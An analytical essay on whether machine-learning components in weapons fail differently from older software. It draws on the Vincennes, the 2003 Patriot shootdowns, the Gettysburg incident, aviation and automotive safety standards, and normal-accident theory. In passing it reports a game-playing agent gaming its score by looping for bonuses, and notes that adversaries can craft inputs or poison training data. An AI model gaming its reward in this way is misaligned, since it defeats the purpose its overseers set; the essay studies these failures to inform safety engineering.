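In the Navy's report, Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Crowe, reviewing the report, noted that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. General George Crist, who headed the command responsible for the region, particularly blamed the officer advising Rogers on air threats, who had passed on the shouted reports without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crist sent him a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense withdrew on Crowe's advice.

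Crist and Crowe also disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it affected the outcome, since an unidentified aircraft was closing on a ship in combat and ignoring its warnings. If Crowe was right, even a perfect display might not have saved the airliner.

A case against the design can be made almost entirely from the Navy's own papers. Four large screens gave the captain and his senior officers their main view of the battle. They showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but not its changing altitude, which somebody had to read as a number on a smaller console display. Yet Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. He recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and look for a way to make the IFF panel follow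 a hooked aircraft automatically. Crowe, who had watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up, wanted the screens to mark aircraft as ascending or descending, and asked for more "human engineering" of the displays.

David Carlson, captain of the Sides, watched the same aircraft climb, detected no fighter radar signals from it, and judged it to be an airliner. So a competent crew could identify the plane correctly from much the same information. But Carlson's ship was not in a gunfight, and he kept his opinion to himself because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had better information than he did.

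The Navy and its critics can both be right, because a system can work as designed and still have a fault in its specification. The IFF panel was designed to keep receiving signals from one area until an operator moved that area, and it worked that way. This would be harmless over open ocean, where no crowded airfield lies behind the target, and Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for such waters. The failure was systematic, since any operator who hooked a departing aircraft and forgot to move the area could make the same mistake.

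### The Patriot returns to Iraq

The Patriot did well against ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, twelve years after Dhahran. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and certainly or probably destroyed every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

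On 24 March a Patriot battery's computers classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and that Patriot crews could fire at in self-defence. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* describes two safeguards that should have protected the aircraft. IFF did not identify it as friendly, and the operator, who had to approve every launch, approved this one. The Patriot missile killed both of the Tornado's crew.

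The Defense Science Board found that the military IFF mode then in use had "performed very poorly", and that the armed forces had seen this in many exercises without fixing it. The Board did not publish the reason. The operator's decision is easier to explain, since the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. That makes sense when a heavy missile attack leaves no time to think. John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory, who studied the Patriot's crews, called the result automation bias, an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled the batteries had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years (since 1991, the year of Dhahran), and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

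After the Tornado, commanders kept the Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from electromagnetic interference, perhaps because the Army had set up its radars in an unusual arrangement. The operator did not know the track was false and brought the battery to "ready" in case it had to fire. But the battery was still in its automatic firing mode, so "ready" amounted to an order to launch. The operator either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

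The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, and nobody has established why. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot interceptor has its own radar and adjusts its course in flight. It may therefore have flown towards the false target, found nothing, and locked on to a real aircraft nearby. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* attributes this explanation to Hawley and presents it only as a guess. The Defense Science Board seems to say instead that the system classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. It also warns that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. Its full report is classified, so a coding defect somewhere in the chain remains possible, but no public account identifies one.

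### Rare errors and many aircraft

Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements were against the wrong target, a rate of 18 percent. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, the Army considered this rate unacceptable, and it led the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre to commission a study of the human side of both shootdowns. The Patriot looks far more reliable when its errors are measured against the amount of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft in the millions.

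Suppose that a battery mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, and fires, once in a million encounters. With $N$ independent encounters and an error probability $p$ in each, the chance of at least one such shootdown is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

For two million encounters, the probability of losing at least one aircraft is $1-e^{-2}$, or about 86 percent, and the expected number lost is two. The number of encounters and the error rate are invented for illustration, but they show that a system that is almost always right can still shoot down friendly aircraft in a short war. Patriot faced only nine hostile ballistic missiles during all those sorties, so an alarm was much more likely to be false than in a massed missile attack.

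The Defense Science Board judged the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software "a poor match" to these conditions. It also found that a battery could be isolated on the battlefield because the links that should have passed on other radars' data were weak or missing. Its main remedy was to give operators more control, which would require changes to the software, the displays and the training. The Army therefore had to rewrite software that nobody had publicly shown to contain a bug.

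### The Gettysburg, 2024

Aegis and IFF were also involved in a shootdown over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18s for Houthi cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The crew of one jet ejected moments before the missile struck, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. None of the published accounts of the Navy's investigation mentions a learned component.

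The aircraft were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after strikes on Yemen, and the cruiser's watch believed every friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, but the people on watch did not know it was faulty that night. Even after a voice on the radio told the ship to stop shooting, the officer on watch did not give any order to hold fire for almost five minutes.

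The official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the carrier's group. The investigators held the captain responsible and, as quoted by Task & Purpose, called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent".

Software also played a part. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault turned out to affect the whole fleet, not only this cruiser. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. So the Gettysburg probably had a bug, but it was one of several causes, and the investigators gave more weight to the crew. Crews had coped with faulty IFF before that night, which suggests that the defect alone was not enough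 to bring down an aircraft.

### What a comparison with bugs leaves out

On the Vincennes and in the 2003 Patriot batteries, the programs did roughly what their designers intended, as far as the public record shows, and investigators still disagree about whether to blame the operators, the displays or the circumstances. People who call learned systems a new kind of problem are often comparing them with older bugs like the Dhahran clock error. If the comparison omits the other two cases, learned systems will look more unusual than they are. Some defence analysts already treat the older systems as relevant experience. In his preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), for example, Paul Scharre recommends drawing on the US military's decades of work with automation when introducing more autonomous weapons.

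The Tornado is the closest match to the mislabelled farm lorry. In both cases a machine attaches the wrong label to a real object without any known defect in its instructions, and a person who has learned to trust the machine may act on the label. The Vincennes is less like the lorry, because the ship's computers held the right altitude and a better screen could have shown it to the captain. The Patriot battery seems to have held no correct identification of the Tornado to show, and neither would a classifier that had mistaken the lorry. But people wrote the Patriot's rules for telling aircraft from missiles, so an engineer with the program and the radar data could in principle find out which rule the Tornado had met.

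## The case for a difference in kind

No such rule exists for the mislabelled lorry, and people who think that learned systems fail in a new way build their case on that difference. No single author sets out the whole case, but its parts recur in the literature and fit together like this:

1. A bug is a departure from a written specification, and "recognise a tank" has no complete written specification.
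2. The behaviour of a learned system sits in weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read as rules.
3. Its errors follow no pattern that a person would expect.
4. So inspection, requirements tracing and debugging have nothing to act on.

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) call machine learning failures "meaningfully different from traditional software failures" in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard. They stressed the difference because software developers and lawyers who saw their examples kept matching them to familiar attacks such as data theft. Kane (2025) makes a similar case about chatbots for general readers in *Why Your Boss Isn't Worried About AI*. The public has learned over 40 years that bugs can do great harm and that engineers can fix them, and Kane thinks the second lesson misleads people about AI.

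### "Recognise a tank"

Programmers usually decide what counts as a bug before they run the program. According to *AI Is Not Software*, they specify test cases in advance, and a program that fails even one is incorrect and needs fixing. This works well for a requirement like "sound the alarm below 500 feet".

A written definition works badly for tanks. "A tracked armoured vehicle with a turret and a large gun" also describes many self-propelled howitzers, and it doesn't help when only the rear of a tank is visible behind a barn. People can use the definition because they already know what a turret looks like, but a program receives only numbers. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take $256^{10{,}000}$ forms, or about $10^{24{,}082}$, and anyone writing a complete specification would have to define which of them show a tank.

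*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) reports that safety engineers traditionally begin with an account of the system's environment. For an autopilot, this might include the aerodynamics, the weather, and the sensors and how often they fail. Physics supplies much of that account, but nobody has a comparable theory of what farmyards look like from the air.

A classifier has no specification for each individual picture, so one wrong label does not show that it is defective. A classifier that mislabels five test pictures in a hundred may still go into service. Cooper and colleagues write that misclassification seems to "turn the notion of 'bug' on its head". They add that developers would usually distrust a model with a perfect score, because it has probably fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones.

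The missing specification supports a difference in make-up. It also gives some support to a difference in methods, because engineers find many faults by checking a program against its specification. But developers can write requirements about error rates, such as "miss no more than five tanks in a hundred, in daylight, at these ranges". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on their draft aviation standard for machine learning, takes this approach. On one slide, a deployed model "is software" and is either correct or incorrect, and the committee judges its correctness by measuring its performance against agreed thresholds. So a learned system can have a specification and breach it, although the specification does not cover which tanks the system may miss.

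Some learned systems fail while following a complete written specification. A 2018 white paper for the defence community by EFF, an American digital-rights group, describes a program that OpenAI researchers trained to score points in a speedboat game. The scoring rule was explicit but wrong, and the boat went round in loops collecting bonuses and never finished the race. This fits the definition of an unintentional failure that Siva Kumar and colleagues use, a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Older weapons software could fail this way too. The identification panel on the Vincennes kept monitoring Bandar Abbas airport exactly as its designers had specified.

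### Weights that nobody wrote

Wood and Rebera give a reason to think that size alone does not explain the opacity of learned systems. However long a hand-written program is, somebody wrote each line for a purpose. A learned system sets part of its own program during training, not necessarily under human oversight. Afterwards, people may not know which parts they chose, which follow logically from their choices, and which are statistical patterns in the data.

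They illustrate the danger with an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The mistake does no harm if a guard has to review the video before anything happens, but it could kill in a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. The operators could not have prevented it by restricting where they used the weapon, because they did not know what would trigger it. By contrast, once someone knew about the Patriot's clock error in 1991, crews needed only to be told to reboot every few hours.

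Kane is no more hopeful about finding the fault in the training data. FineWeb, a popular collection of text for training language models, holds about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of large parts of such a collection, so it may not be traceable to any single sentence.

That argument is about chatbots, and it is weaker for a classifier that an army might train on its own pictures. At five seconds each, one person could look through 50,000 labelled pictures of vehicles in about 70 hours. The check would catch lorries that an annotator had marked as launchers. It would probably miss a subtler cause of failure, such as the network learning to associate launchers with the muddy fields where most of them happened to stand.

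The fact that nobody wrote the weights supports only the claim that learned systems are made differently from older software. The claim about methods depends on nobody being able to read the weights, which interpretability researchers are trying to change. Not everyone needs to read them. Aviation experts quoted in Aerospace America's *Myths Busted* point out that regulations require flight crews to understand how a system behaves, but not necessarily how an AI works inside. This addresses the worry about pilots better than the worry about accident investigators, who often need to look inside.

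### Errors that look alien

The best-known statement of the alien-error argument in writing on weapons is in Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune on neural networks that could identify ordinary objects about as well as people. When the researchers showed the networks images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks labelled them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

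Scharre accepts that any system will make some mistakes, but objects that the network's mistakes are "completely alien to humans", so an operator cannot easily guess what it will get wrong next. Scharre treats the ability to predict mistakes as one of the two parts of control over an autonomous system, along with the ability to step in when it goes wrong.

The absurd confidence is less mysterious than it looks. In the usual design, the network first gives each label a raw score $s_i$ and then converts the scores into probabilities:

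$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose a picture of static scores 1 for lorry, 2 for tank and 8 for launcher. The formula gives "launcher" a probability of 99.7 percent. The probabilities must add up to one, so the network has to divide them among the labels it has, even when none fits. The formula does not measure whether the picture resembles anything in the training data. EFF made much the same point in 2018, writing that such classifiers cannot detect when an input is strange. An engineer who understands the formula would therefore expect high confidence on some nonsense pictures, but could not predict which label each would get.

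This premise is the weakest of the three. Nguyen and colleagues produced many of their images by altering pictures at random and keeping the changes that raised the network's confidence. The results prove that alien errors exist, but they give little evidence of how often a camera above a road would encounter one by chance. Images that an enemy designs on purpose are a separate problem.

Many everyday errors of learned systems do follow a pattern. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs of these systems "are neither random nor unpredictable", because they reflect the statistics of the training data. All three work for aerospace companies that would like to certify such systems, but their point is sound. If a classifier's training pictures contained hardly any snow, most people would expect it to do badly in snow.

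Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a prominent critic of careless uses of AI, gives the alien-error premise only partial support. *AI Deployment Lessons Learned* (Cummings, 2024) lists "Failure modes can be surprising" among five lessons. But the first lesson is that human errors in operating a system give way to human errors in coding it, which makes the failures sound familiar. *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI* (Cummings, 2025) covers crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2022 and 2023 under headings such as perception, planning and "Unexpected Actions by Others", which could also describe problems in human driving. Another slide includes the criticism "GOFSE is missing", which apparently refers to good old-fashioned systems engineering.

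Hand-written software can also make mistakes that no person would. In 2003 a Patriot battery displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference. Scharre lists the F-22s' trouble at the International Date Line as an example of how rule-based systems can behave unexpectedly, and writes that such systems and neural networks "share a common problem" in their opacity.

If learned systems really failed without any recognisable pattern, testers and commanders would not know where to look for failures. That would support a difference in methods but not in make-up, since any kind of program can fail bizarrely.

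### What aviation's software standard requires

Safety standards are useful evidence about methods because engineers and regulators write them for practical reasons and have little stake in the philosophical question. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, developers write code from requirements and must be able to show which requirement each piece of code serves. They also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If no test runs a line, either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement.

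Bezzecchi and colleagues explain why both checks break down for neural networks. Developers can link a network's weights to requirements only to a limited extent. Coverage also fails as a measure of testing. A conventional program containing the instruction "if the altitude is below 500 feet, sound the alarm" does different things at 400 and 600 feet, so testers need at least two cases to try both paths. A typical neural network performs the same multiplications on every picture, so testers can reach 100 percent coverage with one picture and learn almost nothing from it.

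The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE reached a similar view in 2021. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* describes itself as a study of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" to certify AI. This is the best evidence for a difference in methods, because it comes from an industry that would have found it much cheaper to keep its existing rules.

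The committee's remedy is a draft standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, that adds a process for setting the model's requirements, managing its data, and training and verifying it. Engineers then turn the finished model into software under the old rules in DO-178C, which remain unchanged. They can trace each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it, but they cannot trace each weight to a requirement.

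The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before installation and stay fixed afterwards. It excludes aviation's two highest criticality levels, A and B, where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. A weapon that chose its own targets would presumably fall into one of those levels.

The standard is also late. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's web page for the committee, WG-114, still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

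European regulators have not finished their rules either. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet answered them in September. In June the agency extended its guidance to symbolic AI, which generally consists of rules that people write, so it does not draw its line between learned and hand-written systems.

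One neural network already has a path through the existing process. Collins Aerospace built a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, and the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on what evidence would satisfy its regulations. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the usual standards were not relaxed. Collins and the regulator deliberately chose an easy case, since the pilot makes the decision and the function is rated level D, among the least critical. The case is also easy because the network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so engineers presumably have right answers to compare it with. Its weights are as unreadable as any other network's, but it has a specification.

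### Hazards without a fault

The car industry distinguished failures caused by a fault from failures without one before it had a standard for AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller crashing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance is insufficient, even if nothing has broken. BSI, Britain's standards body, gives emergency braking as an example of a system the standard covers. A car might brake hard on a motorway because its radar classified a metal plate on the road as a stationary vehicle, even though every component worked as designed. In December 2024 ISO added a third document, ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles.

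Engineers found that their standard for malfunctions did not cover systems that perceive the world, and then found that learned systems needed a separate document. Someone who believes the failures differ in kind can read this as engineers admitting it.

But ISO 21448 also covers software that doesn't learn. Its scope includes functions that depend on situational awareness derived from "complex sensors and processing algorithms". A radar with hand-written logic fits that description, and the metal plate could fool one. The distinction carmakers drew first is between malfunctioning and not being good enough, and ordinary software can fail in either way. If ISO's standards applied to missile batteries, the Tornado shootdown would probably fall under ISO 21448.

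The radar lacks a complete specification even though nobody trained it, and the trained altitude network has one. The specification is therefore missing because the task is to recognise things, and engineers have faced this problem for as long as they have built machines to do that. The problem is more common in learned systems because people mostly use them for tasks that nobody could write rules for.

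ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is better evidence for a difference in kind, because ISO published it even though ISO 21448 already covered poor performance. But it shows only that engineers needed more guidance, not that they faced a new kind of failure. It covers "output insufficiencies" as well as systematic and random hardware errors, which combines the concerns of ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, and a draft had a clause on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems. The aviation industry wrote a supplement to DO-178C for object-oriented programming, a common way of organising code, and nobody concluded that object-oriented programs fail in a different way.

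Some of the new paperwork may also exist because two professions have to learn to work together. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that people who build safety-critical systems and people who build learned ones have different norms, standards and cultures. ISO has since marked ISO 21448 (in October 2025) and ISO/PAS 8800 (in February 2026) for revision, so the division between the two documents may change.

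### Whether the old methods have nothing to act on

The argument's conclusion is too strong as it stands. Colijn and Podar (2025) go furthest with it in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, arguing that people cannot control or measure what they do not understand, and that states should therefore regulate the classification algorithms in weapons, not only the outcomes. Their evidence is thin and relies heavily on invented scenarios, such as one in which a weapon meant to reduce gunfire attacks celebratory fireworks. They are also wrong that people cannot measure what they do not understand, since the aviation committee proposes to measure the performance of models whose weights it cannot read.

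Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that older security methods miss some attacks on learned systems. In seven of the 11 kinds of deliberate attack they list, the attacker violates no access control and sends the system inputs just as a legitimate user would. A security team looking for break-ins would not notice these attacks, and a law against break-ins would not cover them. Yet Microsoft responded by extending its existing process. Its engineers now have to consider these attacks before release, and it uses a "bug bar" to rate the new weaknesses alongside ordinary software vulnerabilities.

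The comparison also depends on which older software people use. In a footnote, Kane concedes that the essay's claims about ordinary software do not hold for distributed systems, code that runs in parallel, or complicated interactions between software and human procedures. The Vincennes had at least two of these features, since it shared track numbers with other ships over a radio link while its crew shouted readings across a room.

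The National Academies list hazard analysis, specification, redundancy, failure analysis, testing, code analysis and monitoring among the basic tools of safety engineering. Engineers can learn little from code analysis about why a learned component gives a particular answer, and specification covers the component's error rates better than its individual answers. The other tools do not require anyone to read the weights. After the system mislabelled the farm lorry as a rocket launcher, an inspector could still find out which pictures the developers had used, who had labelled them, what error rate the army had accepted and which written rule had been applied to the label. The inspector could not learn from any of this which of several million weights to change.

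## The case for a difference of degree

An inspector with the complete code of a large hand-written weapons program might not understand it much better than a learned system. Engineers have never fully understood their biggest military programs, and some people conclude that learned systems only bring more of the same trouble. Others reach that conclusion by arguing that accidents come from the way parts interact, whatever the parts are made of, or that every software failure is a design failure, whether or not the system was trained. Any one of these arguments can fail without weakening the others.

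### Code that nobody fully understands

Scharre says that rule-based systems and neural networks "share a common problem", partly because modern programs are so large. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 for some programs after rigorous testing. Even at the lower rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, though many of them would be harmless. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, but that program had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the same labour would be infeasible for a larger one.

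An error count does not show that a program is opaque. Parnas (1985) made the case for opacity much earlier, in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The paper explained why he thought nobody would ever be able to trust the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft, had resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the initiative.

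A small change in the input to analogue machinery usually produces a small change in its behaviour, so engineers can calculate how it will behave between the points they have tested. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny difference in its input can send it down another path. Programmers try to predict what it will do by imagining each step in order. But a program that reacts to several outside events at once has no fixed order of steps, and Parnas wrote that the result is "systems that nobody can understand completely".

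The missile-defence program also lacked a trustworthy specification. It had to tell warheads from decoys, and nobody could know before the battle what either would look like to the sensors. Parnas doubted that even human experts could separate them reliably. A mathematical proof would show only that the code matched the specification, which might itself be wrong. Nobody could test the program under realistic conditions, because that would require a nuclear war. Recognising a tank is easy by comparison, since people can do it.

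He had an even lower opinion of the AI of the time, which people built by asking experts for their rules of thumb and writing them into a program. Programmers added a rule whenever they found a case the old rules missed, and ended up with programs whose behaviour they could not predict. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. Wood and Rebera now describe hand-coded symbolic systems of this kind as generally transparent.

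Older systems could make errors as strange as those of any classifier. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet missile-warning system reported five incoming American missiles after its satellites detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, so he reported a malfunction.

Older weapons software was opaque too, but engineers can do more to make it clear than they can with a learned system. In 1977 managers at two Navy laboratories asked Parnas to rebuild one of the Navy's real-time programs using better methods. He wrote complete requirements, divided the program into modules and specified each module precisely before anybody coded it. He reported that such methods reduce errors but do not eliminate them. They work because people chose the program's structure and can choose a clearer one. Engineers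 have no comparable way to rearrange a trained model's several million weights into modules with stated purposes.

GAO's auditors did not need to understand the whole Patriot program to find the clock error. They only had to suspect the clock and examine the few instructions that dealt with it. In a neural network, the weights that produce a wrong answer are often the same ones that produce right answers. A problem found in both kinds of system can therefore be a serious obstacle in a network even if it is only a nuisance in older software. Scharre concedes something similar when he calls the challenge "even more difficult" for neural networks.

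The source of failure also differs, because a typical neural network is a continuous function and lacks the sudden jumps that Parnas blamed. But a continuous function can be so steep in some directions that a tiny change to the input changes the label. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) notes that an image classifier can fail after a change to a single pixel. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) notes that rule-based systems have worked in nuclear operations for decades, though they often do poorly in situations their rules do not cover. Learned systems have additional weaknesses, since an enemy can craft inputs to fool them or tamper with their training data, and in 2019 there was no known solution to the crafted inputs.

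Some writers reply that opacity hardly matters if a weapon has proved reliable in tests. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain*, argues that explanations are useful mainly to designers and troubleshooters, and much less to the soldiers who use a weapon. That is plausible, but the dispute over methods is largely about the work of troubleshooters, who need explanations even on Wood's view.

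The reply also assumes that good test results will carry over to service. The sociologist John Downer argues that the calculations regulators use to predict the reliability of new airliners cannot work in principle. He says they work in practice because of how engineers manage reliability in aviation, an approach he thinks is highly specific to the industry. Airliners fly every day in much the same conditions, but years may pass before a weapon is first used in a war.

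### Accidents that no single part causes

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Scharre bases his account of the accident on Perrow's book.

The accident began when moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Automatic safeguards stopped the turbines and started emergency pumps, but somebody had left a valve closed and the water could not get through. A repair tag for other equipment hid the control panel light for that valve. The reactor overheated and shut itself down, but its core kept producing heat. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open, and its indicator light failed as well.

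All of those faults were in place within 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes but took two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one, and a third of the water in the core escaped. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost a billion dollars.

Perrow called such accidents normal because he expected them to happen sooner or later in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, as he used the term, unrelated parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling leaves little time to step in before one failure leads to the next. Adding safeguards does not necessarily help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

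The theory does not depend on what a system's parts are made of, and Scharre applies it to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons, including clumsy displays, poorly trained crews, jamming, hacking, coding errors and civilian objects that resemble targets. A weapon with hand-written targeting rules could fail for any of these reasons.

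Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because they are opaque, closely connected to other systems and faster than a nuclear reactor. This is a claim about degree. Maas adds that a biased algorithm that advises on prison sentences does real harm but is less likely to set off a normal accident, because courts work slowly enough for people to notice mistakes. The same sort of algorithm on a battlefield would leave them no such time, so the difference in risk comes from tighter coupling rather than from learning.

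Williams and Yampolskiy come closest to saying that the difference is one of degree. They write that lethal autonomous weaponry increases the danger of normal accidents "not because it provides new kinds ..." but because the potential harm is much greater. A machine designed to kill can do more damage in an accident than one that is dangerous only when it malfunctions.

That passage is about autonomy, however, and the next part of their paper, which is about learning, suggests a difference in kind. They warn that a system trained in a noisy environment to make it robust may still have catastrophic failure modes that never appeared in training. They add that image classifiers work in a way people cannot comprehend. So they support a difference of degree for autonomous weapons, but not clearly for learned ones.

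*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes how decades of automation had already reduced what operators of air-defence systems contributed to individual engagements. If so, weapons with AI would continue a trend that began long before machine learning. The 2003 Patriot crews, who were trained to trust the software, fit this account well. But the trend concerns how much is left for people to do, and a crew can lose control to a hand-written program or a trained one even if the two have different faults.

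The mislabelled farm lorry is a difficult case for Perrow's theory because one classifier got one picture wrong, with no chain of faults and no time pressure. The theory could explain how a wrong label passed through the rest of a weapon and led to a launch, but not why the label was wrong.

Perrow's critics also deny that accidents are inevitable. High reliability theory grew out of studies of organisations with unusually few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres. It attributes their record to constant training, backup systems and close attention to small failures. People have to recognise a small failure before they can learn from it, and Maas suspects that with opaque AI they often will not know what a near-accident looks like. If he is right, a method that kept older systems safe works badly on learned ones, so this argument for a difference of degree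 also points to a difference in which safety methods work.

### Training as a form of design

In December 2019, members of the System Safety mailing list, where engineers discuss safety-critical systems, discussed the Microsoft and Harvard catalogue of machine learning failures in a thread called *Failure Modes in ML*. Jones (2019) was unimpressed by the catalogue, writing that "machine learned models are essentially programs" and that it was no surprise that programs do not always behave as people expect.

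Hunter (2019) thought it "a bit too early" to classify these failures as software failures and consider the matter settled. He compared them with the official definition of a systematic failure. Learned failures meet the first half of the definition because they follow from definite causes, namely the learning process, the environment and the data. The second half requires that a change to the design or the manufacturing process can eliminate the failure, and Hunter left open whether it can. He thought the answer depended partly on whether developers freeze the system after checking it or let it keep learning and acquiring new faults.

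Ladkin (2019) doubted that anyone could determine the combined effect of rounding in a network that performs trillions of calculations on rounded numbers. At Dhahran, auditors could work out the effect of a single rounding error by hand. But an effect that nobody can calculate is not necessarily random, and rounding will seldom change the label a network assigns unless two labels were almost tied.

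Engineers had trouble with fitted numbers well before neural networks became common. Williams and Yampolskiy describe the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own coefficients while running. Such a controller might hold a machine steady for a long time, but a steady machine produces very little information, so the coefficients slowly drifted until the machine began to oscillate violently. The oscillation supplied better data, the controller corrected itself, and the machine steadied again. The bad coefficients came from data with too little variety, not from a programmer, and a classifier's blind spot for snow arises in much the same way. Engineers worked out the cause and could reduce the problem with added safety measures or more complex controllers.

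The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued for decades that accidents in software-heavy systems come from inadequate control over the whole system and can happen without any part breaking. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws lessons for AI from her work and treats safety as a property of the technology together with the people and institutions around it. On this view, whether a given component was trained is one detail among many. For the lorry, an analyst would start from the harm (a strike on a farmer) and ask which controls, most of them outside the classifier, should have prevented it.

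Khlaaf, who also recommends one of Leveson's methods, agrees that failures of both kinds are systematic but believes that learned models do not fit an assumption behind software safety standards. Those standards, which ask for stricter methods where the danger is greater, assume that engineers determine what a program does by how they design and build it. The design of a learned model settles "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Khlaaf adds that static analysis, which examines code without running it, and formal verification, which proves properties of code mathematically, do not carry over to such models.

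This weakens the argument considerably. Anyone could say which design change would remove the failure of the Patriot's clock, whereas engineers know only that some change to the data or the training would remove the failure with the lorry. Both failures are systematic, but engineers cannot tell from that what to change.

### When every copy fails together

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators in case it lost outside power, and 30-foot walls in case of flooding. In 2011 an earthquake cut the power and caused waves of more than 40 feet, which flooded 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. This was a common-mode failure, because one event defeated safeguards that the designers had counted as separate.

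Copies of a program are an extreme case, and the F-22s over the Pacific show that fleet-wide failure is older than learned weapons. The danger lies in how the errors bunch. Suppose that each of $n$ weapons has a probability $p$ of attacking the wrong target on a given day. The expected number of wrong attacks is $np$ in any case, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely the number varies from day to day, is

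$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}\ \text{if the weapons err independently},\qquad n\sqrt{p(1-p)}\ \text{if they all err together.}$$

If each of 1,000 weapons has a one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day, they make one wrong attack a day on average. If the errors are independent, ten or more happen on about one day in ten million. If all the weapons share a single flaw and meet its trigger together, there are no wrong attacks on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day every weapon attacks the wrong target.

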